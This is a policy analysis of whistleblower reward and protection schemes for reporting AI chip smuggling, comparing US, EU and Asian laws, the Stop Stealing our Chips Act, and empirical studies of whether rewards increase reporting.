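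Under FinCEN's proposed rules, workers in the United States could complain to the Labor Department about retaliation and, in some circumstances, sue in federal court. Cooley's *FinCEN Proposes New Rules for AML Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* adds that nobody could stop a person from contacting the Treasury or the Justice Department, and that workers could not sign these rights away. A confidentiality agreement with a chip supplier should therefore not stop someone from reporting sanctions violations. An employee who reported only an export violation could be less sure of protection, because the programme covers violations of the listed statutes.

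#### A programme that has yet to pay

FinCEN has accepted tips for years without paying awards under the new programme. It received at least 270 distinct tips between 2021 and May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2026). It launched a website for tips in February 2026 (National Law Review, *What's that Sound?*, 2026) and published the proposed rule on 1 April, with public comment open until 1 June.

The bureau will not process or pay awards until the rule is final, and no final version seems to have appeared by December 2026. McGuireWoods' *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) describes a $300 million fund, supplied by penalties, that would pay for the awards, so money is not the obstacle. People who have already sent tips to FinCEN would not need to resend them, but anyone who has applied for an award would have to reapply. An insider who risks a career by reporting now would be relying on rules that could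 still change.

### The Justice Department's two pilots

The Justice Department's Criminal Division began a three-year pilot in August 2024 that pays for information about certain corporate crimes. The information must lead to the forfeiture of more than $1 million in net proceeds. The department can then pay up to 30% of the first $100 million and up to 5% of the next $400 million, for a maximum of $50 million. It can also decide to pay nothing.

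It is unclear whether this programme covers chip smuggling. A law-firm overview in National Law Review claims that it includes export control violations involving microchips and servers. But when the department widened the list of subjects in May 2025, it named trade, tariff and customs fraud and sanctions offences, not export controls. The department's National Security Division, rather than its Criminal Division, supervises export prosecutions, which adds to the doubt. A lawyer could still argue that false shipping papers are a form of trade fraud.

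If the argument succeeded, the pilot would fill one gap in FinCEN's scheme, because it pays out of forfeited money. It gives whistleblowers no new right to sue an employer, but the department can consider retaliation when deciding how leniently to treat a company.

On 20 October 2026 the department announced a second pilot, the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026), a person whose tip leads to criminal charges can receive $10,000 to $30,000 at around the time the charges become public. Other programmes may take years to pay, because they wait for the case to end and for the government to collect money. The Treasury has committed $25 million to the pilot, which will run for an initial three years.

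This pilot covers health care fraud and fraud against certain federal departments' programmes, such as food assistance and student aid. It does not cover chips. The department may add other kinds of fraud later.

Paying early would suit a low-paid witness to smuggling who could not wait years for an uncertain percentage-based award. But the maximum payment is roughly what a single H100 cost in 2025, which might persuade a warehouse worker but probably not a sales manager who would be risking a career. Crowell & Moring warn that paying before a trial is risky because prosecutors need only probable cause to file charges. The department could pay for a case it later loses, and people might exaggerate to get charges filed. Under the new programme, people who receive an early payment can still seek a larger award elsewhere.

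### Suing under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when somebody has defrauded it of money. The person normally receives 15 to 25% of what the government recovers if the Justice Department joins the case, and 25 to 30% if it doesn't. Employees, contractors and agents can sue over retaliation. The act is the oldest of the routes described here, since Congress passed the original version in 1863 to deal with fraud by suppliers during the Civil War.

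Illegally exporting a chip does not in itself take money from the government. The exporter may face a fine, but courts have generally held that a fine no regulator has yet imposed is not a debt for this purpose. A whistleblower would need another connection to public money, such as a company evading customs duties on the same servers or a laboratory buying chips with a federal grant and reselling them abroad.

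A lawsuit also exposes the whistleblower more than a tip does. The complaint stays sealed while the government investigates, but when the court unseals it, the whistleblower's name usually becomes public. Someone with relatives in a country that profits from the smuggling might decide not to sue for that reason.

| US route | Who can use it | What it pays | Protection against retaliation | Gap for chips |
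| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC programme | Individuals with original information about securities violations | 10–30% of money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million | Lawsuit for double back pay, after a report to the SEC | Needs a securities violation |
| BIS tip line | Anyone | Nothing | General criminal law; employment law in some states | No payment and no dedicated protection |
| FinCEN programme | Individuals anywhere, with exceptions for certain foreign officials and people convicted over the violation | 10–30% of money collected, once the rules are final | Labor Department complaint, sometimes a federal lawsuit | Needs a Treasury or Justice Department case under a listed law |
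| Corporate whistleblower pilot | Individuals who played at most a minimal part in the crime | Up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited, then up to 5% | No new right to sue | May not cover export controls |
| Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program | Individuals whose tips lead to charges | $10,000–30,000 | No new right to sue | Covers other kinds of fraud |
| False Claims Act | Private persons who bring a lawsuit | Usually 15–30% of the recovery | Lawsuit for double back pay | Needs a loss of public money |

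### Laws written for AI whistleblowers

Lawmakers have also begun to protect people who report dangers from AI, but they meant these laws mostly for the staff of AI developers. The laws would do little for a data center technician, a freight forwarder or a reseller's employee.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and requires the largest of them to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. It protects employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's own transparency rules, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes ordinary technicians, even at a company such as OpenAI, and the staff of forwarders and resellers, who don't work for a developer. California's general labour law would protect these workers better,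 provided they are employees there.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people by protecting current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, but it would not pay them. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

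The bill's subject matter is closer to chips than SB 53's. It covers breaches of federal law related to developing or using AI, and security failures that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology. A technician at an AI company who learned that a colleague was sending servers to a prohibited buyer would have a reasonable argument for protection. But a freight company or a reseller of computer parts is hard to describe as an AI company, so the bill might not protect their workers who handled the same servers in transit.

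The European Union has the opposite problem, because its law protects many kinds of people but covers few violations involving chips. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, self-employed workers and the staff of contractors and suppliers, so it could cover all three kinds of chip worker. The EU AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the AI Act, but the AI Act does not control where chips go.

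The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation. A technician with evidence that a developer had hidden such a training run could report it as a breach of the Act, but knowing only that 500 chips were missing from an inventory would not be enough.

### Reporting from the places chips pass through

A separate European Union rule on sanctions, Directive 2024/1226, requires member states to make serious sanctions violations a crime and to extend the Whistleblower Directive's protections to people who report them. States had until May 2025 to put it into national law, and several missed the deadline. A freight forwarder's employee who reports AI servers going to Russia should be protected wherever the rule is in force.

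The same employee would have a weaker claim if the servers were going to China, because EU sanctions do not ban AI chip exports there and a breach of American export law is not a breach of EU law. Some countries go further than the directive requires. Germany protects reports of any criminal offence under German law, including serious breaches of its own export controls. But German law mainly protects reports to the employer or to designated European authorities, so a worker who wrote directly to BIS might lose protection.

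The United Kingdom's Employment Rights Act 1996 is unusual in that it can protect workers who report a crime or a breach of a legal obligation even if it happened abroad and under another country's law. An employee in London who told a manager that the company was breaking US export controls could therefore qualify for protection. Workers can also report breaches of British export controls to HM Revenue and Customs.

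Going directly to an American agency is riskier because the British worker would have to meet stricter conditions, including that the report is not for personal gain. The act makes an exception for rewards under legislation, but that probably means British legislation. So an insider who contacted FinCEN hoping for an award might weaken their case against a British employer.

Singapore has no general law protecting whistleblowers, although it is one of the main trading centres for AI hardware. Its government has said that it has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does act when smugglers break Singaporean law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about where the servers would end up. A reseller's employee could give the police evidence of a similar lie, but would have little legal protection if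 the employer found out and dismissed them.

Malaysia offers more on paper. Its Whistleblower Protection Act 2010 covers people in private companies who report crimes to a Malaysian enforcement agency. It keeps their identity confidential, gives them immunity from legal action over the report and forbids retaliation. Agencies may also pay a reward. Since July 2025, anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips through Malaysia has had to notify the government at least 30 days in advance. Shipping without this notice can therefore break Malaysian law, and a freight forwarder's employee who reports it could have a right to protection under the Act.

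This protection applies only if the employee reports to a Malaysian agency. Telling BIS first would not qualify, even if BIS were better able to act on the information. Agencies can also withdraw protection from a whistleblower who took part in the offence, which could discourage the people who packed the servers or prepared the false papers from reporting.

Taiwan's Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act, which took effect in July 2025, covers only government bodies and enterprises that the state owns or controls. This leaves out most of Taiwan's chip and server industry, which is private and makes much of the world's AI hardware. The law could protect a customs official who reports a suspicious shipment, but generally not an assembly worker who saw the same servers leave the factory.

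China's Export Control Law gives anyone the right to report suspected violations of Chinese export controls and requires the authorities to keep the person's identity confidential. The Ministry of State Security also pays for reports of threats to national security. Under rules from 2022, most awards are up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the ministry can pay more for exceptionally valuable reports.

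These rules protect China's export controls, such as those on rare earths, not America's. A technician in Shenzhen who reported smuggled Nvidia chips to BIS could be prosecuted for giving intelligence to a foreign body, which can carry life imprisonment in the most serious cases. A colleague who found out and reported the technician to the Chinese authorities could collect a reward.

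## What would the Stop Stealing our Chips Act change?

An insider whose tip leads only to a BIS fine currently earns no award. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay that person 10 to 30% of what BIS collected, and would let employees sue if their employer punished them for reporting. It had not become law by early December 2026.

### How far the bill has got

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the original *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in April 2025. Three months later, the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal urging BIS to create a reward scheme itself, limited to advanced chips going to "foreign adversaries", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

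Representative Thomas Kean introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, in November 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed a revised version of its own bill by unanimous consent on 20 May, meaning no senator objected. The House then kept the Senate bill "at the desk", according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, so its leaders could bring it to a vote without sending it to a committee.

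Kean also tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. He filed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* with the House Rules Committee in June, but it is unclear whether the House voted on it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names three chip measures in the Senate's version of the defence bill, but not this Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders cleared the same three for the final version in early December. The final text had not yet come out, so a late addition was still possible. Otherwise, the House would have to pass the Senate's version of the Act before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, or the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

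### Why supporters want to pay for tips

Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, argues that neither BIS nor the exporters can fully see where AI chips end up, but employees of server makers, distributors, resellers and data centers often can. TechInsights exposed the TSMC case only after TSMC had shipped millions of chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, estimates in *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* that Huawei obtained enough silicon for more than a million AI processors. An employee could have prevented much of this by reporting the first orders.

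Insiders might also help BIS prove its cases. Grunewald notes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that the company knew about a violation. Trade statistics rarely provide that evidence, but a salesperson's emails could.

IAPS lists several other organisations that have recommended a reward programme at BIS, including the Center for a New American Security, American Compass and the US-China Commission, which advises Congress and made the recommendation in its 2025 annual report. These endorsements show that the idea has wider support, but they aren't evidence that it would work.

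### Which violations and which people it covers

The U.S. Senate's version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which is the one that passed, covers any breach of the export rules that BIS enforces, including those on chipmaking equipment, aircraft parts and many ordinary industrial goods, although it mentions AI chips only in its introductory findings. It should also cover breaches of the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, so a data center's sales staff could report a customer who was using chips without the necessary licence.

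Foreign nationals qualify. The bill excludes US federal employees acting within their duties and individuals on the Treasury's main sanctions list, the BIS Denied Persons List, or the BIS Entity List. The original bill excluded only people on the Treasury list. An engineer at Huawei could still qualify even though Huawei is on the Entity List, because the exclusion applies to listed individuals. A customs officer in Malaysia could probably also qualify, but would not under FinCEN's proposed rules.

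The information must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, and the Commerce Department must not already know it from another source. Whistleblowers can't just repeat a news story or a government report, unless they were the source of the allegation in it.

### From a report to an investigation

Commerce would have 120 days after the Act takes effect to open a secure online portal, or update an existing one, and to start the reward programme. People could also report anonymously outside the portal, directly or through a lawyer, although Commerce could require their name before paying them.

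Commerce would have 60 days from receiving a report to decide whether it was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. The original bill would also have required it to finish most investigations within another 180 days. The Senate replaced that deadline with a duty to act "with urgency" and finish within a reasonable time. It also required Commerce to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days, instead of every 30. The sponsors' announcement of the bill's passage, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mike Rounds), still gave the interval as 30 days.

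These changes make the programme easier to run but worse for whistleblowers. Grunewald argues that few insiders will risk their careers if they may have to wait a decade for payment. Commerce could also tell whistleblowers very little in an update, because it could decline even to confirm that an investigation exists. The bill gives whistleblowers no remedy if Commerce misses a deadline.

The table compares the two Senate versions with the House bill as Kean introduced it, before the committee amended it.

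| Provision | Senate original, April 2025 | Passed by the Senate, May 2026 | House bill as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updates to the whistleblower | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 |
| Time limit for investigations | 180 days, unless particularly complex | "Reasonable" | "Reasonable" |
| Payment of awards | Commerce may pay | Commerce may pay, if the information was sworn | Commerce must pay |
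| Minimum fine for an award | None | None | More than $1 million |
| Cases brought by other agencies | No award | No award | Award at Commerce's discretion |
| Money kept for future awards | No explicit reserve | Estimated outstanding awards | $100 million, or pending awards if higher |

### What a report could earn

The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum civil penalty for a violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal sale of $100 million could therefore lead to a penalty of $200 million and a whistleblower award of $20 million to $60 million. If two people submitted a report together, they would split the award equally.

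The percentage applies to the money Commerce actually collects, so the same tip could be worth far less:

| Outcome of a tip about a $100 million sale | Fine collected | Award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller pays the maximum penalty | $200 million | $20–60 million |
| The seller settles for $40 million | $40 million | $4–12 million |
| BIS imposes $200 million but can reach only $5 million | $5 million | $0.5–1.5 million |
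| The seller has no reachable assets | Nothing | Nothing |
| Officers seize the chips before export and BIS imposes no fine | Nothing | Nothing |

A whistleblower might get nothing if the government seizes the chips before they are exported, even though that could be the best result for the government. The bill's opening clause offers rewards for information that leads to fines or the forfeiture of property, but its award clause pays only for fines. The House bill also calculates awards only from fines. BIS can fine an attempted export, so the whistleblower might still receive an award if BIS did so.

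Awards from criminal cases could also be small. The Export Control Reform Act caps criminal fines at $1 million per violation, and fines under other laws would not count toward an award. Someone who provided the key evidence for a prosecution as large as the Supermicro case could therefore receive little if BIS did not impose its own penalty. Under the House bill, Commerce could pay the whistleblower an additional amount for another agency's case if the same information had also led to a successful export enforcement action.

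However, the new programme would be a large improvement when BIS imposes a penalty alone. Under it, an insider who prompted the Seagate case would have received $30 million to $90 million instead of nothing.

The Senate and House bills treat small cases differently, which matters if the programme is to be a model for chip monitoring. An illegal sale of 16 H100s, the threshold in the MIRI draft, would carry a maximum penalty of about $1 million at 2025 prices. A fine of that size would earn the whistleblower $100,000 to $300,000 under the Senate bill. The House bill pays an award only if the fine is more than $1 million, so the same report might earn nothing.

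IAPS suggests that whoever discovered the violation in the TSMC case could have received $300 million from a possible $1 billion fine. The arithmetic is right, but the Senate bill would reward individuals, and TechInsights, which discovered the violation, is a company. An employee of TSMC or of the company that placed the orders would have had a clearer claim.

### When there is nothing to collect

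Many smugglers use small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. If the United States cannot reach a reseller's assets, the whistleblower receives nothing, because the bill funds awards only from collected penalties and sets no minimum payment. Grunewald considers this the most notable concern about the programme, and the hardest to predict. Collecting a penalty abroad may require help from a foreign government with different priorities, and a small reseller may be unable to pay the penalty for a large diversion.

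He replies that many of the companies involved can pay. Some, like Supermicro, are American, and even foreign companies such as TSMC often have American assets, customers or banks. IAPS adds that BIS already collects fines from many violators. Both points suggest the programme would produce some large awards, but they don't help a clerk who works for a reseller that has no money.

The clerk's best hope of being paid would be evidence against a richer company. The bill covers anyone who causes a violation, so if the clerk's emails showed that an American supplier knew where the servers were going, BIS could fine the supplier. If the reseller had deceived the supplier, BIS might have nobody to fine. It could still use the report to add the reseller to the Entity List and try to cut off its supplies, but the clerk would receive no money.

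Under the Senate bill, the tipster in Singapore's 2025 fraud case, over $390 million of servers, would have earned nothing from the prosecution there unless BIS also collected a fine. IAPS reports that the arrests followed an anonymous tip, and takes this as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. However, IAPS does not identify the tipster, who could equally have been a competitor.

### Protection at work and confidentiality

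The bill would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower for reporting a violation or helping an investigation. The employee could sue directly in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. The deadline for suing would be six years after the retaliation or three years after the employee learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Someone who knowingly reported false information would lose the protection.

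A drafting flaw in the Senate bill could leave employees who report only to their manager unprotected. The bill lists reports to an employer among the acts it protects, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. A court could well follow the Supreme Court's reading of securities law in *Digital Realty* and exclude people who had reported only internally. The House bill solves the problem by explicitly protecting internal reports. It also forbids employers to stop anyone from contacting Commerce about a possible violation, which the Senate bill does not.

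Foreign workers could qualify for awards, but the bill's ban on retaliation probably would not cover workplaces abroad. US courts generally assume that a law does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicates that it does, and nothing in the bill extends the ban to foreign workplaces. An employee in Kuala Lumpur could qualify for millions of dollars but probably could not sue in the United States if a Malaysian employer fired them.

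The Act would generally bar Commerce from disclosing information that might reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity, even in response to a freedom of information request. However, Commerce might have to disclose that information to a company accused in a public proceeding, and federal prosecutors could share the evidence with potential witnesses or defendants during a criminal investigation. Commerce could also pass the information to other US agencies and foreign law enforcement without the whistleblower's consent.

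Other US agencies would have to keep the information confidential under the same rule. Foreign police would only have to give whatever assurances Commerce considered appropriate. This could endanger a whistleblower whose employer has friends in the local police, or whose report accuses a customs officer.

### Could BIS handle the reports?

A precise tip could save an export control officer weeks of searching, but someone would still have to visit a warehouse to check it. Grunewald noted in June 2025 that BIS had only one such officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. According to testimony at a congressional hearing in February 2026, BIS had 11 stationed overseas. Four of the five countries where BIS tightened its licensing rules in November 2026 are in Southeast Asia.

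The bill's breadth could make this worse. Commerce would have to open a formal investigation into every credible report, even one about a minor breach involving an ordinary machine part. If BIS received a tenth as many tips as the SEC did in fiscal year 2025, it would have to assess about 50 a week. There is no good way to predict the actual number, because export violations have far fewer witnesses than securities fraud.

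IAPS replies that insiders would provide better leads, with more context and evidence. It adds that BIS received a 23% budget increase for fiscal year 2026 and plans to hire more agents. Better leads would help if they replaced weaker ones, but BIS would first need enough staff to sort the leads.

Supporters also expect the programme to pay for itself. The bill creates an Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would use fines to pay for awards, the portal and the investigation of whistleblowers' reports. The maximum penalty for one $100 million sale would exceed BIS's entire budget for fiscal year 2025, which was $191 million. But penalties that large are rare. According to IAPS, the median yearly total for all export penalties since fiscal year 2011 is $29 million, and the lowest is $2.4 million.

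Under the Senate bill, the Fund would receive only fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information or began because of it. This does not match the plan of supporters Grunewald and IAPS, who both argue that BIS's existing penalties would provide enough money to start the programme. BIS would have to cover the start-up costs from its existing budget until it collected a fine in a whistleblower case, which could take years. The programme would therefore have the least money to deal with reports when the first ones arrived.

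IAPS raises the opposite concern about later years. Once BIS had paid all outstanding awards, it could spend what remained in the Fund on general enforcement, which might tempt it to seek unjustified penalties. The bill limits this temptation by returning most of any surplus to the Treasury at the end of each year. IAPS would go further by restricting the Fund to awards and the programme's core work.

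### Would employees bypass their own companies?

Grunewald and IAPS raise most of these objections in order to answer them, so opponents might put them more strongly. One objection is that an employee hoping for an award might report a violation to BIS without telling the company, which would then lose the chance to stop it. The company could also lose the leniency BIS offers for voluntary disclosure, because it generally has to come forward before the government learns about the violation from someone else.

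According to IAPS, the Semiconductor Industry Association has said that its members let employees report illegal diversions anonymously within the company, but has not named the members that do. IAPS argues that these channels offer much weaker incentives than a large award, and that three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal year 2021 had tried to report internally first. It adds that the SEC can pay an employee whose internal complaint led the company to report itself.

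The Senate bill does not clearly include that last safeguard. Suppose an employee tells a manager about an illegal sale, the company discloses it to BIS the next week, and the employee then sends in the same information. Commerce would already know it from another source, so the employee might not qualify for an award. This risk and the doubtful protection for internal reports both give employees a reason to go straight to BIS, which is what companies fear. The House bill avoids the award problem by making an exception for the original source of the information.

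The bill bars awards to compliance staff and auditors for information they obtained through those roles, unless they reported it internally at least 120 days earlier or reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation. A third exception allows awards for reports needed to prevent significant financial harm. This exception fits securities fraud better than chip smuggling, because a shipment to a military laboratory may cause no financial harm. A compliance officer who discovered such a shipment might have to choose between reporting it immediately and remaining eligible for an award.

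### False reports and staged violations

Large awards could also attract exaggerated claims. Under the version that passed, Commerce could pay only for information submitted under penalty of perjury, a condition the original bill lacked. It could also ban people who repeatedly sent reports it judged not credible. Neither rule would do much about an anonymous person abroad, whom Commerce could not identify and American prosecutors would struggle to reach. The sworn statement also makes it harder for honest people to remain anonymous. The SEC handles this by having the whistleblower's lawyer keep a signed declaration, but the Senate bill leaves Commerce to work out its own method.

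Grunewald argues that staging a violation in order to report it would rarely make sense, since a group that did so and paid a $10 million fine would get back only $1 million to $3 million. He concedes that somebody could profit by causing an employer to break the rules, but knows of no case of this happening under other successful programmes.

Unlike FinCEN's proposal, the Senate bill has no explicit rule for people who took part in the violation. A sales director who arranged an illegal export and then reported it would not personally have to pay the company's fine. Commerce could still refuse the director an award, perhaps by arguing that the director obtained the information through a crime. But uncertainty about awards could discourage a junior employee who packed the servers on the director's orders from reporting the export. The bill gives neither of them immunity from prosecution.

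### Would the government want to use it?

The programme would depend on the Commerce Department's willingness to enforce its rules. If Commerce decided not to fine a large company, perhaps to protect trade talks or a favoured exporter, the insider would receive nothing. Under the Senate bill, Commerce "may" pay an award after collecting a fine but does not have to, and the bill provides no specific right of appeal. The House bill makes payment compulsory once the fine exceeds $1 million, although Commerce would still decide whether to impose a fine and its size.

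This is a real risk because policy on chip sales to China has changed often. An employee might report an illegal sale of a kind that the government would be willing to license by the time BIS finished investigating. The near-unanimous votes in Congress show that lawmakers want stricter enforcement, but those votes would not bind a future Commerce Secretary in any particular case.

Grunewald mentions an alternative that would rely less on BIS, in which individuals could sue export violators themselves and keep part of the penalty, as they can under the False Claims Act. Congress could allow this alongside the reward programme. But a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that such lawsuits under the False Claims Act were unconstitutional, and the US government urged an appeals court to overturn the decision. The Justice Department can also ask a court to dismiss a False Claims Act case, so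 an unwilling administration might still be able to stop cases under a similar system for exports.

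## Do rewards bring in more and better reports?

An insider who knows about hidden chips could gain from reporting them, but could also lose a great deal. In a simple model, the insider should report if

qA + m > rL

Here A is the award, q is the chance of receiving it, and m is the value, in money, that the insider places on doing the right thing. L is the loss the insider would suffer if an employer or government found out who reported, and r is the chance of that.

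Suppose an insider has a 10% chance of receiving $20 million and a 30% chance of losing $5 million. The expected award is $2 million and the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the insider should report even if m is zero. A 10% chance of an award isn't especially pessimistic. If investigators pursue half of all good reports, 40% of those investigations end in a fine, and the government collects half of the fines, then q is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

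But if the award takes seven years to arrive and the insider discounts future money at 10% a year, the $2 million is worth only about $1 million today, and the insider would do better to keep quiet. The calculation also assumes that people care only about the average payout. Someone on a technician's salary might well prefer a certain $500,000 to a 10% chance of $20 million, even though the certain payment would cost the government a quarter as much on average.

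The term m is the hardest to measure. It may be negative for someone who sees reporting as a betrayal, and an offer of money may change it. If a large award makes the insider feel like a mercenary, raising A lowers m and could shrink the left side of the inequality.

### When the loss includes prison

Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years. Suppose an insider would need at least $50 million to accept such a sentence. With a 30% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $15 million, so with a 10% chance of being paid (q), the award would have to exceed $150 million. If exposure also stops the insider from collecting, the award could be paid only in the 70% of cases where the insider isn't exposed, and it would have to exceed about $214 million.

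Cutting the chance of exposure from 30% to 3% would reduce the necessary award to about $15.5 million. No realistic increase in awards could have as large an effect.

Money cannot compensate for some losses. A parent who expects the police to punish their children may refuse any sum unless the family is already safe. Large awards can also make exposure more likely, because neighbours and security services notice when a technician suddenly becomes rich.

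### What happened when whistleblowers could earn more

Most of the evidence about rewards comes from corporate fraud in the United States. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

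In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The US government pays for much of the country's healthcare, so healthcare employees can often sue under the False Claims Act and keep part of the money recovered. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for how heavily the government regulated each industry and how hierarchical its companies were. Frivolous suits, defined as those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, were less common in healthcare than elsewhere.

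This is suggestive, but the percentages imply only about twenty healthcare cases. Nurses and billing clerks may also have other reasons to speak up, such as concern for patients. The study could include only frauds that somebody had exposed, so its figures do not show how likely an employee who knows about a fraud is to report it.

Successful employee whistleblowers in the sample received $46.7 million on average, but this average comes from only three settled cases, which took between five and ten years. Outside reward programmes, information about wrongdoing is hard to sell. Dyck and colleagues mention a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy who approached a short seller, a plaintiffs' lawyer, a newspaper and the government. He got a small consulting contract from the lawyer and nothing from the others.

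*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has better evidence about cause and effect. Three appeals court decisions at different times made False Claims Act suits more lucrative in some parts of the country than in others. This let Dey and colleagues compare affected courts with unaffected ones, using more than 5,000 suits from 1994 to 2012.

Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more suits. The share of suits that the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%, so the extra suits don't seem to have been worse than the existing ones. The department also investigated for 36.5% longer. Dey and colleagues take the longer investigations as a sign that the information was more valuable, although confusing cases can also take longer. The larger incentives did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had first complained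 inside their company.

The two studies find effects of very different sizes, probably because they measure different things. Dyck and colleagues compare an industry where employees could often earn a reward with industries where they usually could not. Dey and colleagues measure what happened when an existing reward became somewhat more generous. There is no reward for chips today, so introducing one would be more like the difference Dyck and colleagues examine.

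Dey and colleagues also followed up to 1,168 whistleblowers to see how reporting had affected them. According to more than a third of the lawsuits, the employer had fired the whistleblower, and only 21% described no retaliation. In the long run, whistleblowers' annual income was about $6,500 lower than that of similar colleagues. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of such losses.

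That comparison is probably too optimistic. The study had no data on individual pay, so it used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who lost a job but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost no income. Dyck and colleagues, by contrast, found that 82% of named employees said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly, though there were only 17 such employees in the sample.

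### Do rewards prevent violations?

A manager who expects an employee to report a fraud might decide not to commit it. This effect is hard to test because the SEC's reward programme began for all listed American companies at about the same time. However, some states already paid people who reported fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that already faced the risk of such paid reports with companies that first faced it when the SEC's programme started in 2011.

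Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* describes a study that used the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to have misstated them. The scores of newly exposed companies fell by up to 22% more. In earlier research on the state laws alone, Lee estimated that exposure to them reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Wiedman and Zhu found that Dodd-Frank's whistleblower provisions deterred aggressive accounting that falls short of outright fraud, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018).

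Protection without payment seems to have done less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against people who reported financial fraud but offered them no money. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that its protections had any effect, though their data ended only two years after the law passed, which may have been too soon to see one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* also suggests that banning retaliation alone may not persuade employees to risk their careers.

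It is unclear how a government hiding chips would respond to the same threat. A listed company has to publish accounts that many employees help to prepare, so honest accounting may be its easiest way to reduce the risk. A government could instead tell fewer people about the chips. Rewards would then still help by making the project smaller and slower, but they might not stop it.

### Money and conscience

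Laboratory experiments can isolate how people react to money. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo ran one with 471 participants in California for *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). Some played managers, who could break the rules to increase their firm's earnings at the expense of participants representing the public. Others played employees, who shared in the gains but could say in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the rules.

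Reporting cost an employee $2.50, but in some sessions it also earned a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. The experiment also varied whether the public knew that rule-breaking cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| Did the public know about the harm? | Could the public send messages? | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
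| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four settings. It made no difference in the fourth, where the public knew about the harm but could not respond, and Butler and colleagues can only speculate about why. Perhaps the employees already felt a moral duty to report, and the money weakened it. Each percentage comes from only about 25 people, so chance may also have played a part.

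Employees in this experiment could report only real violations, so the results provide no evidence about false accusations. They also don't show how people behave when they might lose more than a few dollars.

A field experiment in Afghanistan came closer to real life and found that rewards could backfire. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2021) asked 2,040 employees at 151 state schools to report confidentially which colleagues had been absent from work. He offered some of them money for each absence they reported. Separately, he told some that the education ministry might see their reports and punish the absentees, and promised others that it would not.

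When colleagues might face punishment, offering a reward lowered the share of employees who reported an absence from 15.2% to 10.4%. When the reports were harmless, a reward raised the share from 6.4% to 12.1%. So the employees did want the money, but many apparently disliked being paid to hurt a colleague. In a later survey, 69% thought it was wrong to report for money, while 42% thought it was wrong to report at all. Rewards reduced reporting only in schools where most employees disapproved of rewards.

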